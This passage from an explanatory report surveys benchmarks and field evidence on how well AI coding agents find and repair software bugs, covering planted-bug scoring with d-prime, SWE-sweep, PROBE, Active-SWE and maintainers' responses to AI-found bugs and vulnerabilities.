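Huryn counts the extra bugs separately and leaves them out of the score, because nobody knows how many there are and some models accumulate real but unimportant ones. That is reasonable, but Sonnet 5.5's lead depends on counting only the bugs on the list. Adding the two columns together gives GPT-6.1 Sol about 110 repairs and Sonnet 5.5 about 78, though these totals are only a rough guide, since different judges graded the two models and many of the extra bugs may be trivial.

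### Why a test needs clean copies

A model can score well on planted bugs by reporting bugs everywhere. Requiring a correct repair, as Huryn does, makes that harder. When the task is only to decide whether code is faulty, the evaluator also needs versions of the same code without the planted bug.

Suppose a model flags 60% of the buggy copies. If it also flags 50% of the clean ones, its warnings carry almost no information. If it flags 5% of the clean ones, they are very useful. A measure from the psychology of perception, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), expresses the difference as one number:

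d′ = z(share of buggy copies flagged) − z(share of clean copies flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z(60%) is about 0.25, and z(5%) is about −1.64. The first model has a d′ of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and the second has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A model that flags both kinds of copy equally often has a d′ of 0, however many bugs it catches.

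We can picture the model giving every copy a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. The scores of clean copies form a bell curve, and those of buggy copies form another of the same width with a higher average. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold catches more bugs and raises more false alarms, but doesn't change d′. With its d′ of 1.9, the second model would flag about 15% of the clean copies if it lowered its threshold enough to catch 80% of the bugs.

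A model that acts on false alarms can break working code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gave two small models correct and incorrect solutions to 20 contest problems. The models had to repeatedly check each program and fix any bug they found, without seeing their earlier changes. In one version, a model could make only one local change per round. Starting from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working program in 29% of these rounds and repaired a broken one in 6%. It sometimes kept adding and removing the same change.

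The result depended on the set-up. When Gemini could rewrite the whole file and started from incorrect programs, it repaired a broken program in 10% of rounds and broke a working one in 7%. Both models are weak by current standards, and they had no stated goal to check the code against. But for stronger models too, testing a bug-fixer only on broken programs would not show how often it breaks working ones.

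Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that tracks whether it judges code to be buggy. When they pushed the activity away from that judgment, the model stopped making changes, so it left every correct program unchanged and fixed none of the incorrect ones. In terms of the bell curves, they had moved the threshold without making the model better at telling good code from bad.

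If only the buggy copies show signs of editing, a model could score well by detecting the edits. To help prevent this, the evaluator can use equivalent mutants as the clean copies, since they change the code's text without changing its behaviour.

In a large project, even a "clean" copy contains bugs that nobody planted, and a model may be right to report them. The evaluator can therefore score only whether the model reports the planted bug, and ignore reports of other bugs in either copy. But if the model reports a problem with the end points of the overlap check in both copies, its correct report on the buggy copy is no evidence that it noticed the change.

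A model with a high d′ can also give mostly false warnings when bugs are rare. Tests often use equal numbers of buggy and clean copies, but in a real project most functions may be clean. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 functions have a bug, and a team uses the model that flags 60% of buggy code and 5% of clean code. It would flag 60 buggy functions and 495 clean ones, so the team would have to check about nine warnings for every bug it found.

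## Can models find and fix the bugs that a project later fixed?

Evaluators can avoid having to choose which kinds of bugs to plant by rewinding a repository to an earlier commit, which still contains the bugs that people later found and fixed. Developers often add a test along with a fix, and evaluators can use that test to check whether a model has repaired the same bug.

Suppose the booking program's developers corrected the overlap check in June 2024 and added a test for back-to-back meetings. An evaluator gives an agent the code from January, with no record of anything later, and asks it to fix any bugs it finds. The evaluator then runs the June test on the agent's version. That test fails on the January code, so if it passes, the agent has fixed the bug. Nobody planted the bug, so the code has none of the clues that planting can leave.

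SWE-sweep, published by Lieret and colleagues on 30 November 2026, uses this method. It has 4,068 bugs in 100 repositories and 22 programming languages. The agent gets one session per repository to find and fix as many bugs as it can, with no hint of what or where they are.

### Choosing the commit

An agent can work for hours on a large repository, so testing it on only one known bug per repository would be wasteful. Lieret and colleagues therefore looked for the commit in each project's history that contained the most known bugs. To find it, they needed to know when each bug appeared and when it was fixed, but a project's records usually include only the date of the fix.

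They estimated the starting dates with the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It relies on a command called `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. In SWE-sweep, the estimate takes three steps:

1. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted. If the fix only added lines, use the lines around them.
2. Find the commit that last changed each of those lines before the fix.
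3. Treat the most recent of these commits as the start of the bug's life.

If one bug was in the code from 2019 to 2022, a second from early 2021 to 2023, and a third from October to December 2021, a commit from November 2021 contains all three.

The estimates can be wrong. If somebody reformatted the overlap check in 2023, `git blame` gives the date of the reformatting, and the bug looks younger than it is. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, discusses a harder case, in which the changes that caused and fixed a bug are in different files. For example, the overlap check might have been correct until someone changed how another file stores end times.

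Measuring how often the algorithm errs is also hard, because researchers who didn't write the code may misjudge which change caused a bug. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) therefore collected fixes in which the developers themselves had named the commit that introduced the bug.

These errors do little harm in SWE-sweep, because Lieret and colleagues used the estimates only to pick up to ten promising commits per project. A bad estimate could make them miss the best commit, but it couldn't make them count a bug that wasn't there, because they then built the project at each of these commits and ran the tests. They counted a bug as present only if at least one of its hidden tests failed on the old code and all of them passed with the project's own fix in place.

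### From 704,386 candidates to 4,068 bugs

| Stage | Candidates left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting past changes | 704,386 | |
| First filter | 146,520 | Duplicates, very large changes, changes without tests, and changes that were not bug fixes |
| Fitting the old code | 19,470 | Fixes or tests that did not fit the chosen commit |
| Reproducing the bug | 9,057 | Bugs that the tests could not confirm at that commit |
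| Quality control | 4,068 | Bugs that a reader could not discover, overly strict tests, and fixes for several bugs at once |

Most candidates that passed the first filter failed the next stage. A patch may not apply to an older version of the code if the lines it changes were different then. Lieret and colleagues had models adapt patches to the older code, and about 1,800 of the final bugs depend on an adapted patch.

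In 60% of the adapted patches, only the position of the change was different. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 5.0% of the bugs with adapted patches and 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This stage probably still biases the benchmark towards bugs in code that changed little over the years, because their patches are the most likely to fit.

### Could a reader discover the bug?

A later fix shows that the maintainers wanted different behaviour, but an agent that sees only the old code might have no way of knowing that. Lieret and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol whether an agent could discover each remaining bug from the repository alone. They kept a bug only if all three models agreed that it could, which ruled out 40% of the candidates.

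The evidence for the correct behaviour could come from outside the documentation. In the scientific library SciPy, a function was meant to check two lists, x and y, for missing values, but it checked x twice. An existing test showed what should happen when y has a missing value. In the testing library Jest, one function converts data to text and another converts it back, so a reader can tell that something is wrong if the data changes on the way. Most of the rejected candidates added a feature, but one from the web framework Rails only sped up a query that already gave the right answer.

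Four of the benchmark's authors then reviewed a random sample of 50 accepted bugs. At least three of the four agreed that 49 of the bugs were discoverable, and all four accepted the remaining one after reading the models' reasons.

However, these reviewers could see the issue, the fix and the tests. It is much easier to see that a line contradicts the documentation when somebody has already pointed to it. Their review is good evidence that the repository contains the information needed to recognise each bug, but it doesn't show how many of the bugs a skilled programmer would notice without help. Lieret and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

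### The best model fixed 4.7%

The agents worked in a simple harness that let them run commands, with a limit of 1,000 steps and 12 hours per repository. The prompt defined what counts as a discoverable bug and told them not to break any passing test. A repair earns credit only if the project's original tests still pass, so an agent that breaks one test can lose credit for all its repairs in that repository.

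GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the most bugs of the seven models, 4.7% or about 190. Running it on all 100 repositories cost about $7,200, or $38 per credited repair. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 2.5% for $224, or about $2 per repair. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite fixed the fewest, 0.1%. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Huryn had tested on planted bugs by October.

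Scores were lower in larger repositories. Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code, 3.3% in those with 100,000 to 500,000 lines, and 1.2% in larger ones. It fixed five of the nine bugs in formulajs, a library of spreadsheet functions, but only one of the 131 in NumPy. The overall score depends heavily on the repositories with many bugs. If every repository counted equally, Sol would score 10.3%.

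One reason may be that agents read only a small part of a large project. Sol opened 6.9% of the repository's files in its median run. Larger repositories also tend to have more known bugs, so these figures can't separate the effect of more code to read from the effect of more bugs to fix.

The agents could have kept working. Lieret and colleagues examined 400 runs by four of the models, and in every one the agent ended the run by declaring the work finished. No run used more than 648 steps or took longer than 5.5 hours.

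Repeated runs helped, but not by much. In the five repositories with the most bugs, a single Luna run fixed 1.6% of the bugs, and ten independent runs together fixed 4.1%. Ten agents working in sequence, each continuing from the previous one's code, fixed 3.5%.

### Finding the bugs was the hard part

In a test on 20 of the repositories, Sol fixed far more bugs when given issue texts than when given line ranges. The full results also cover a weaker model and more combinations of hints.

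| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files that the fixes changed | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges that the fixes changed | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

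When Sol had a description and location for each bug and nothing else to do, it failed to fix only 13% of them (last row), compared with 95% without hints. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in the work that the hints made unnecessary. The 13% includes bugs that were too hard for Sol to repair and any whose hidden tests reject a good repair.

That work involves more than finding the right place in the code, as the rows with line ranges show. In the main test, too, Sol repaired the bug only 24% of the time even when it edited every file that the project's fix had changed.

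Every prompt with hints also gave the number of bugs, so some of the rise from 4.8% to 11.0% may come from knowing that number rather than from the file names. An agent that knows there are 30 bugs may keep searching after an agent without that information would have stopped.

Handling many bugs in one session was harder for Luna, the weaker model, than for Sol. When the models had issue texts and line ranges, giving each bug its own run raised Sol's score by 9 points and Luna's by 39. Luna could evidently make most of the repairs, but not while working through a long list. Agents can also break a working repair with a later change, which happened in 42 of the 400 runs that Lieret and colleagues examined.

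Separate runs also let an agent use more computing time on each bug, which may explain some of the gain. Lieret and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison without hints, because a prompt for a single bug has to identify that bug.

### Asking for a failing test instead of a repair

Two benchmarks from earlier in 2026 also use bugs from projects' histories, but set a smaller task. *TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to expose the bug with a test, but not to repair it. Its 2,389 tasks come from 1,552 pull requests in 482 repositories. The model is told which functions the developers' own tests called and given documentation of what those functions should do. It then writes tests and, by the paper's formula, succeeds if at least one fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

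Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, at 16.06%. GPT-5 mini improved from 12.79% to 17.27% when it could explore the repository as an agent, and at least one of its five attempts succeeded 29.7% of the time. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

In one failure, GPT-5 mini correctly identified incomplete calendar settings as a likely source of trouble. But its test crashed on a missing setting before it reached the faulty code, so it would have failed on the repaired version too.

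The documentation is the weak point of the design. Many functions had little or none, so Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write it after reading the repaired code. They argue that this leaks nothing because the agent never saw which lines the fix had changed, and a check with GPT-5 found leaks in only 16 of the 1,552 pull requests. But a description of the repaired code can include a rule that the project never wrote down. If the booking program had no documentation, the agent could see `<` in the repaired check and write that an interval excludes its end point, giving the model the one fact that shows the old code is wrong.

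A comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that this matters. For a subset of tasks, they replaced good human-written documentation with the machine-written kind. The success rates of all six models rose, by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Clearer writing could explain some of the increase, but so could extra information about the correct behaviour.

### Naming the files

Like SWE-sweep, Active-SWE requires a repair, but it directs the agent to the files that the developers' fix changed. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, compare the task to reviewing recently edited files before opening a pull request. They built 1,663 tasks and used 400 for the main test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 20.0%. On a subset of the tasks, it fixed 26% without issue reports and 59% with them.

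Naming the relevant files makes the task much easier. GLM-5.2 completed 15.0% of a sample of tasks when it received only the relevant files, and the same share when the list included five others. Its score fell to 10.0% with 20 extra files and to 2.5% with all the source files in the repository. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 40 tasks, so 2.5% would be a single success, but the decline is consistent with SWE-sweep.

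An agent can narrow its own search by reviewing a project a few files at a time. Li and colleagues tried this with GLM-5.2 on two small libraries, pflag and Click, each with ten known bugs. The model fixed none of the bugs when it reviewed a whole library in one run, but it fixed two in pflag and one in Click when it reviewed a few files at a time. That is too few to tell how well the approach works in general.

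Active-SWE also has 252 tasks with at least two known bugs, all of which the agent has to fix. Kimi K2.6 completed 13.8% of the single-bug tasks but only 1.2% of the multi-bug tasks. A model with a 13.8% chance of fixing each of two unrelated bugs would fix both 1.9% of the time, or in about five of the 252 tasks. Kimi completed three, which is weak evidence that having several bugs makes each one harder to fix.

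### Repairs that earn no credit

SWE-sweep gives no credit for repairing a real bug that the maintainers never fixed. Lieret and colleagues had two models count the distinct bugs that agents tried to fix across all 100 repositories. Sol tried to fix about 4,000 and earned credit for about 190. Opus 5 tried to fix about 390 and earned credit for about 50. By this count, roughly one in seven of Opus 5's attempts repaired a known bug, compared with about one in 20 of Sol's, even though Sol's score is more than three times as high.

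Nobody checked whether the other repairs were correct. Lieret and colleagues chose not to penalise them because many may fix real bugs, and Paina and colleagues found that most of the bugs agents reported in their own benchmark were real. In Active-SWE, human experts compared a sample of the valid bugs that models revealed with the recorded bugs. They found a match for 48% of the sampled bugs from Claude Opus 4.8 but only 9.6% of those from GPT-5.5. The 4.7% score on SWE-sweep therefore measures recall for bugs that people reported and fixed, and Sol could have repaired many more real bugs than the score includes.

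A good fix can also fail a hidden test that is too strict, such as one that requires the exact wording of a new error message. Lieret and colleagues filtered out tests like this, then ran a stricter check in which a model looked in the repository for support for everything the hidden tests required. It found that support for 87.6% of the bugs, so up to about 12% may still have a test that is too strict.

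The fixes are public, so models may also have seen them during training. Liu and colleagues found that models scored higher on bugs from before 2023 and suspect that this exposure is the reason. Li and colleagues found no consistent trend over time. In SWE-sweep, Sol made only one repair in NumPy, which suggests that it did not rely much on remembered fixes there.

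## How should bug reports be graded when nobody knows all the bugs?

A bug report that matches none of the reference bugs may be a false alarm, or it may describe a real bug that nobody had noticed. Suppose the booking program has one reference bug, the faulty overlap check, and an agent submits three reports:

- Back-to-back bookings clash.
- Meetings imported from another calendar end a minute early.
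- The program crashes if a meeting has no end time.

The report about back-to-back bookings matches the reference bug. The import report also describes a real bug, which cuts a minute off each meeting, though no user has complained. The crash report is a false alarm, because the booking form never accepts a meeting without an end time. The agent's precision is therefore one in three, but its validity rate, the share of its reports that describe real bugs, is two in three.

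An evaluator can calculate precision using only the list of known bugs. The validity rate also requires judging the reports that don't match any bug on the list, which an expert, a panel of language models or the project's own maintainers could do.

### Most reports used to be false alarms

In 2025, people who checked agents' bug reports by hand rejected most of them. *Agents reported thousands of bugs, how many were real?* (Butler and Gregory, 2025) presented SM-100, a set of 100 known bugs from more than 80 repositories. Butler and Gregory run Bismuth, a company with its own coding agent. Each agent received the files from the parts of the project that the bug's fix later changed, but no description of the bug.

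Bismuth's agent found 10 of the 100 bugs, and the next best found seven. Of the reports from OpenAI's Codex, 45% were valid, compared with 25% from Bismuth and 16% from Anthropic's Claude Code. Three other agents submitted roughly 900 to 1,300 reports each, with validity rates between 3% and 10%. At a 5% validity rate, a developer would have to read 1,000 reports to find 50 real bugs. One agent filed 70 reports for a single issue.

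A company that comes first in its own test invites suspicion, although these validity rates put a competitor well ahead. Butler and Gregory also describe how a false alarm can look convincing. For example, a function may not check that a number is within its permitted range, but the missing check is harmless if every caller has already checked.

### A list made from 18 months of fixes

By late 2026, most reports from the better models were real. The evidence comes from PROBE, which Paina and colleagues published in October. They took 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025, and went through the 13,254 commits that followed up to 1 July 2026. They built the list of reference bugs in four steps:

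1. A language model picked out 4,296 commits that fixed bugs and described each bug separately, which gave 4,763 candidates.
2. A program traced the repaired lines back to the January code. It dropped bugs in code that didn't exist yet, leaving 3,345.
3. An agent with access to the project's full history checked whether each bug was already present in January, leaving 2,501.
4. A model merged duplicates, leaving 2,457.

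Unlike SWE-sweep, PROBE doesn't confirm each bug with a failing test. It can therefore include bugs that are awkward to test, but its list depends on the judgement of language models. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bugs by hand, they rejected 12. A model that audited the same 100 rejected 17, but only six of those were among the 12. The researchers decided that the model's audit was too unreliable to use as a filter and kept every bug.

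The model had rejected 8.5% of the full list but 17% of this sample, so the sample probably has a higher share of doubtful bugs than the full list. Adjusting for that suggests about 10% of the list is wrong. Even a perfect agent would then have a recall of only about 90%. These errors are a real flaw, but they can't explain why the best agent reached only 20.8%.

### Matching reports to the list

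A repository with 500 reference bugs and 300 reports has 150,000 possible pairs, and asking a language model about each one would be expensive. A cheap filter first compares the line numbers, wording and names in the code, and keeps a pair if any of six similarity measures is high enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether fixing either bug in a remaining pair would also fix the other.

Paina and colleagues tested this method on 17,177 pairs of reports, of which experts had confirmed 67 as matches. The filter removed 97.3% of the pairs and none of the 67. Over five runs, the judge found 65 or 66 of the matches each time and wrongly accepted at most one other pair. One of the filter's thresholds had been partly tuned on the same projects, which makes its results look slightly better than they should, but on separate data the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates.

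Matching is accurate and costs only $5 to $8 per 1,000 reports, but it does not show whether an unmatched report describes a real bug.

Of the ten models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best recall (20.8%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best precision (8.1%). The models with higher recall mostly achieved this by filing more reports. When Paina and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna from low to extra high, its recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3% and its cost rose from $8 to $131, but its precision stayed near 7%.

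### The precision of a perfect bug finder

Maintainers had not fixed every bug by July 2026, so an agent that found exactly the bugs they will eventually fix would still have many unmatched reports. To estimate how many, Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the rate at which maintainers fixed the January bugs. Based on these curves, maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of them within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. Only 2,457 of the agent's reports would match a bug fixed by July 2026, so its precision would be between 26% (2,457 / 9,400) and 47% (2,457 / 5,200).

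The choice of ten years is somewhat arbitrary. The curves fit the observed fixes about equally well, but one implies that maintainers would fix 13,000 bugs given unlimited time, and another implies 748,000. Eighteen months of fixes aren't enough to determine how many bugs a project has. Even the lowest ceiling is about three times the best agent's precision, so the cut-off date explains only part of the gap.

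### A panel that has to demonstrate the bug

To find out how many of the unmatched reports were real, Paina and colleagues sampled 100 reports from each of nine models and had other models judge them. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every report. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it too, and if those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive. The researchers told each judge to demonstrate the bug with input that a real user could supply, which should catch a report like the one about the missing end time.

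Excluding inconclusive results, the panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched a reference bug and 84% of those that didn't. The validity rate was between 89% and 95% for six of the models, but 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 71% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are far higher than SM-100's, although the two tests used different judges and bugs.

One of the researchers then graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's answers.

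| Researcher's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Not a bug | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 |

The panel and the researcher agreed on 122 (93%) of the 131 reports where both reached a verdict. But in all nine disagreements, the panel accepted a report that the researcher rejected. The panel also confirmed most of the reports that the researcher was unsure about. By the researcher's verdicts, between 103 (57%) and 146 (81%) of the 180 reports were real, while the panel confirmed 147.

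The panel therefore seems somewhat lenient. The human check supports the claim that most reports were real but leaves the exact share uncertain. Expert judgement also has limits, since a researcher who knew the benchmark well couldn't decide on almost a quarter of the reports.

The panel cost $0.86 per report, over 100 times as much as matching. Judging all 8,285 reports from GPT-5.6 Sol's best run would cost about $7,100, six times what the run cost, so evaluators are likely to judge only a sample.

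### One session per repository

These results come from a harness that splits each of the 20 projects into small groups of files and starts a separate session for each group, for a total of 740 sessions. In each session, the agent receives the full text of its files, a description of the project, and excerpts of other code that calls those files or is called by them. It can also open any other file.

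Paina and colleagues compared this with simpler set-ups. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Set-up | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% | $1 |
| 740 sessions with a minimal prompt | 1,826 | 5.8% | 8.3% | $18 |
| 740 sessions with the full harness | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |

In a single session, Luna submitted about three reports per repository and stopped. Even if each report had matched a different reference bug, its recall would have been under 3%. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved similarly, submitting 86 reports in all and reaching a recall of 0.6%. Most of the improvement came from splitting the work, and the extra information added a little more. Precision fell, which suggests that the few bugs an agent reports in a single session are more often ones that maintainers also notice.

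The harness is one reason not to compare PROBE's recall directly with SWE-sweep's repair rate. GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8% of the bugs in PROBE and fixed 4.7% in SWE-sweep, but in PROBE it had many sessions per repository, worked on smaller projects and didn't have to repair anything. With one session per repository, Luna reported only 0.9% of PROBE's bugs but repaired 2.5% of SWE-sweep's. A model can't repair more bugs than it finds, so the higher repair rate must come from differences in the prompts, the projects and the choice of bugs, since SWE-sweep includes only discoverable ones.

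### Estimating how many bugs are left

If two searches of the same code are independent, the overlap in the bugs they find gives an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations when they can't catch every animal.

Suppose one search finds 30 bugs, another finds 20, and 6 bugs are in both lists. The second search found 6 of the first search's 30 bugs, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the bugs, and it found 20 in total, there must be 100:

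total ≈ 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

Together the searches found 44 different bugs, so about 56 would be left.

This estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same bugs. Suppose the code has 200 bugs, 40 easy to find and 160 hard. One search finds 24 easy bugs and 6 hard ones, and the other finds 16 easy and 4 hard. They would share about 10 bugs, nearly all of them easy, so the formula would give 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The searches would appear to have found most of the bugs because they found most of the easy ones.

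Language models tend to find the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran Luna nine times and counted how often other models found each reference bug. The other models found 5% of the bugs that Luna missed in every run and 87% of those it found in every run.

Their repeated runs also show how far the formula can undercount. After merging duplicates, an average Luna run has about 2,640 findings, and another run repeats 57% of them. The formula gives a total of about 4,600 from two such runs. But ten runs produced 7,472 different findings, and each of the last five still added hundreds.

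Some of those extra findings must be false alarms. The statistical model that best fit the runs has a stable core of recurring findings and an unlimited number of rare ones. A fixed repository has a limited number of bugs, so if new findings never stopped, nearly all of them would eventually be false. Keeping only the findings that all ten runs reported raised precision to 10.5% but lowered recall.

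Two searches that look for different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Sol's run at medium effort made 6,675 reports, about 6,300 of them valid judging by the panel's rate, and found 16.9% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. If Sol and the maintainers had searched independently, those figures would imply about 37,000 bugs in total, or one for every 30 lines of code. That is probably much too high, because agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs.

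### Agents and maintainers find different bugs

Paina and colleagues had a model sort all the bugs into 33 types. These are some of the largest differences.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled special value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for one kind of supported input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
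| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The bug in the booking program's overlap check is a wrong comparison, the type that agents report most. If the program claimed to support repeating meetings but handled only weekly ones, that bug would be the type that maintainers fix most. An agent can find a wrong comparison by reading one line closely, but to notice missing code it has to know what should be there.

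Maintainers also fixed more bugs that show up only in a particular environment, such as one operating system (10.8% against 4.7%), and more that a person has to see on screen (3.8% against 0.7%). This is probably because people use the software while agents mostly read its code. Even among bugs of the same type, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

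These results could mean that agents miss the bugs that matter, or that maintainers would fix what agents find if they had the time. Paina and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that if time were the only limit, the bugs maintainers left alone would be of the same types as the ones they fixed. They estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs agents report would still be unfixed in ten years.

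That argument works only if maintainers choose from all the bugs in the code, but they can choose only from the ones they know about. Users report what goes wrong for them, and a wrong result for a rare input may go unnoticed for years. The different types could therefore reflect what users run into as well as what maintainers care about.

Maintainers' lack of time could explain low precision, because it leaves real bugs off the reference list, but it can't explain low recall. Apart from errors in the list, maintainers thought all the reference bugs were worth fixing, and the best agent missed 79% of them. So agents do miss many bugs that matter. Maintainers would need to read the agents' reports to judge whether the other bugs agents find matter too.

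### What happens when maintainers see the reports

Maintainers know best what their software is meant to do, but they often don't reply to bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Language models classified the reports and the maintainers' replies, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. In 396 of the reports, an AI system had discovered the bug.

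| Maintainers' verdict | AI-discovered bugs | Reports with no known AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| Invalid | 12.1% | 27.8% |
| No clear verdict | 62.4% | 43.0% |

Among the reports that got a verdict, maintainers accepted 67.8% of the AI-discovered bugs and 51.3% of the others. The difference disappears when comparing reports to the same project in the same quarter, so it isn't evidence that AI systems are more reliable than people. The validity rate could also be anywhere between 25.5% and 87.9%, depending on how many of the undecided reports are valid.

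Many of these reports seem to have gone unread. Fewer than 20% of the AI-discovered bugs got a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 71 had no clear verdict and no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a problem that no user has run into, especially if nobody is available to answer questions about it.

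The mistakes in rejected reports are often about context. In SM-100, for example, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 warned that an attacker could change a web address in the project Browser-use, and a person replied that the address was a fixed value in the code, which no attacker could change. Maintainers also rejected 24% of the reproducers (inputs or programs meant to trigger the bug) that were clearly AI-generated (8 of 34), compared with 5% of the others.

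When reporters had used AI to reproduce a bug, the odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high, after accounting for differences such as project and date. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. To test their own advice, Liu and colleagues submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs after rerunning every reproducer and promising to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the rest. That is a much better result than usual, but the bugs came from fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs until it fails. Such failures are easier to prove than a broken convention like the one in the booking program.

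### Anthropic's ledger

The largest public record covers vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of those its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or 12% of those reported.

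The 94.2% and the 12% measure different things. The firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers already know about it or will never fix it. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable sign of impact, but that number lags because fixes take a long time. The firms also focus on the findings that look most serious, so their rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't reviewed.

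The record has also had problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed it for the security company VulnCheck nearly five months into the project. Anthropic reported 421 fixes on its summary page but listed 202 in its detailed ledger, along with 245 findings it had withdrawn. Among the vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

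Garrity thinks the withdrawals cast doubt on the firms' validity rate, then 91.4%. The withdrawals are a reason for caution, but comparing them with the number of fixes makes them look worse than they are, because fixes arrive late. Double counting was also a problem, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November mainly because many of the reported findings were duplicates.

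### curl

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have described in detail how they handle AI bug reports. They stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after a flood of poor submissions had pushed the share of confirmed vulnerabilities below 5%. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, and that by October the new problem was "high volume, high quality". He finds the reports far too long but praises their reproducers.

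Accurate reports can still overstate a bug's importance. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts that the curl team spent hours on them and accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that was already documented. In June, a security engineer spent a week on curl, probably using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The team was treating one of those as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Daniel's week*.

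In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the service's reports, 91% identified a real bug and 11% identified a real vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong included a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

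These verdicts help decide between the two readings of PROBE. The curl team had not known about most of these bugs, and it dealt with 30 of the 41 real ones before Stenberg wrote about them. Evidently, maintainers with enough time will fix many of the bugs that agents find. But Stenberg calls the findings trivial, says that AI tends to find problems "no user ever ran into", and is considering leaving the programme if this continues. curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, so scans of other software may turn up more serious bugs.

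## How can bugs that need specialist knowledge be tested?

The curl team could judge Anthropic's reports because it knows how curl is supposed to behave. Some bugs take knowledge of a whole field to recognise, such as chemistry or processor design. Here are four examples:

- A chemistry program converts its grid to another unit of length but leaves a density cutoff in the old unit, so it applies the cutoff in the wrong places.
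- One thread, a part of a program that runs alongside others, stores a result and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. Another thread waits for the flag before reading the result. On some processors it can still read an old value, because the processor may reorder memory operations unless the program forbids it.
- A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, speeds up a program by replacing `x * 2 / 2` with `x`. But if numbers wrap round to 0 after 255, the original expression turns 200 into 72, so the compiler has changed what the program does.
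- A programmer scales a data set by its overall average and then sets part of it aside to test a machine-learning model. The training data now carries information about the test data, so the test score can be too high.

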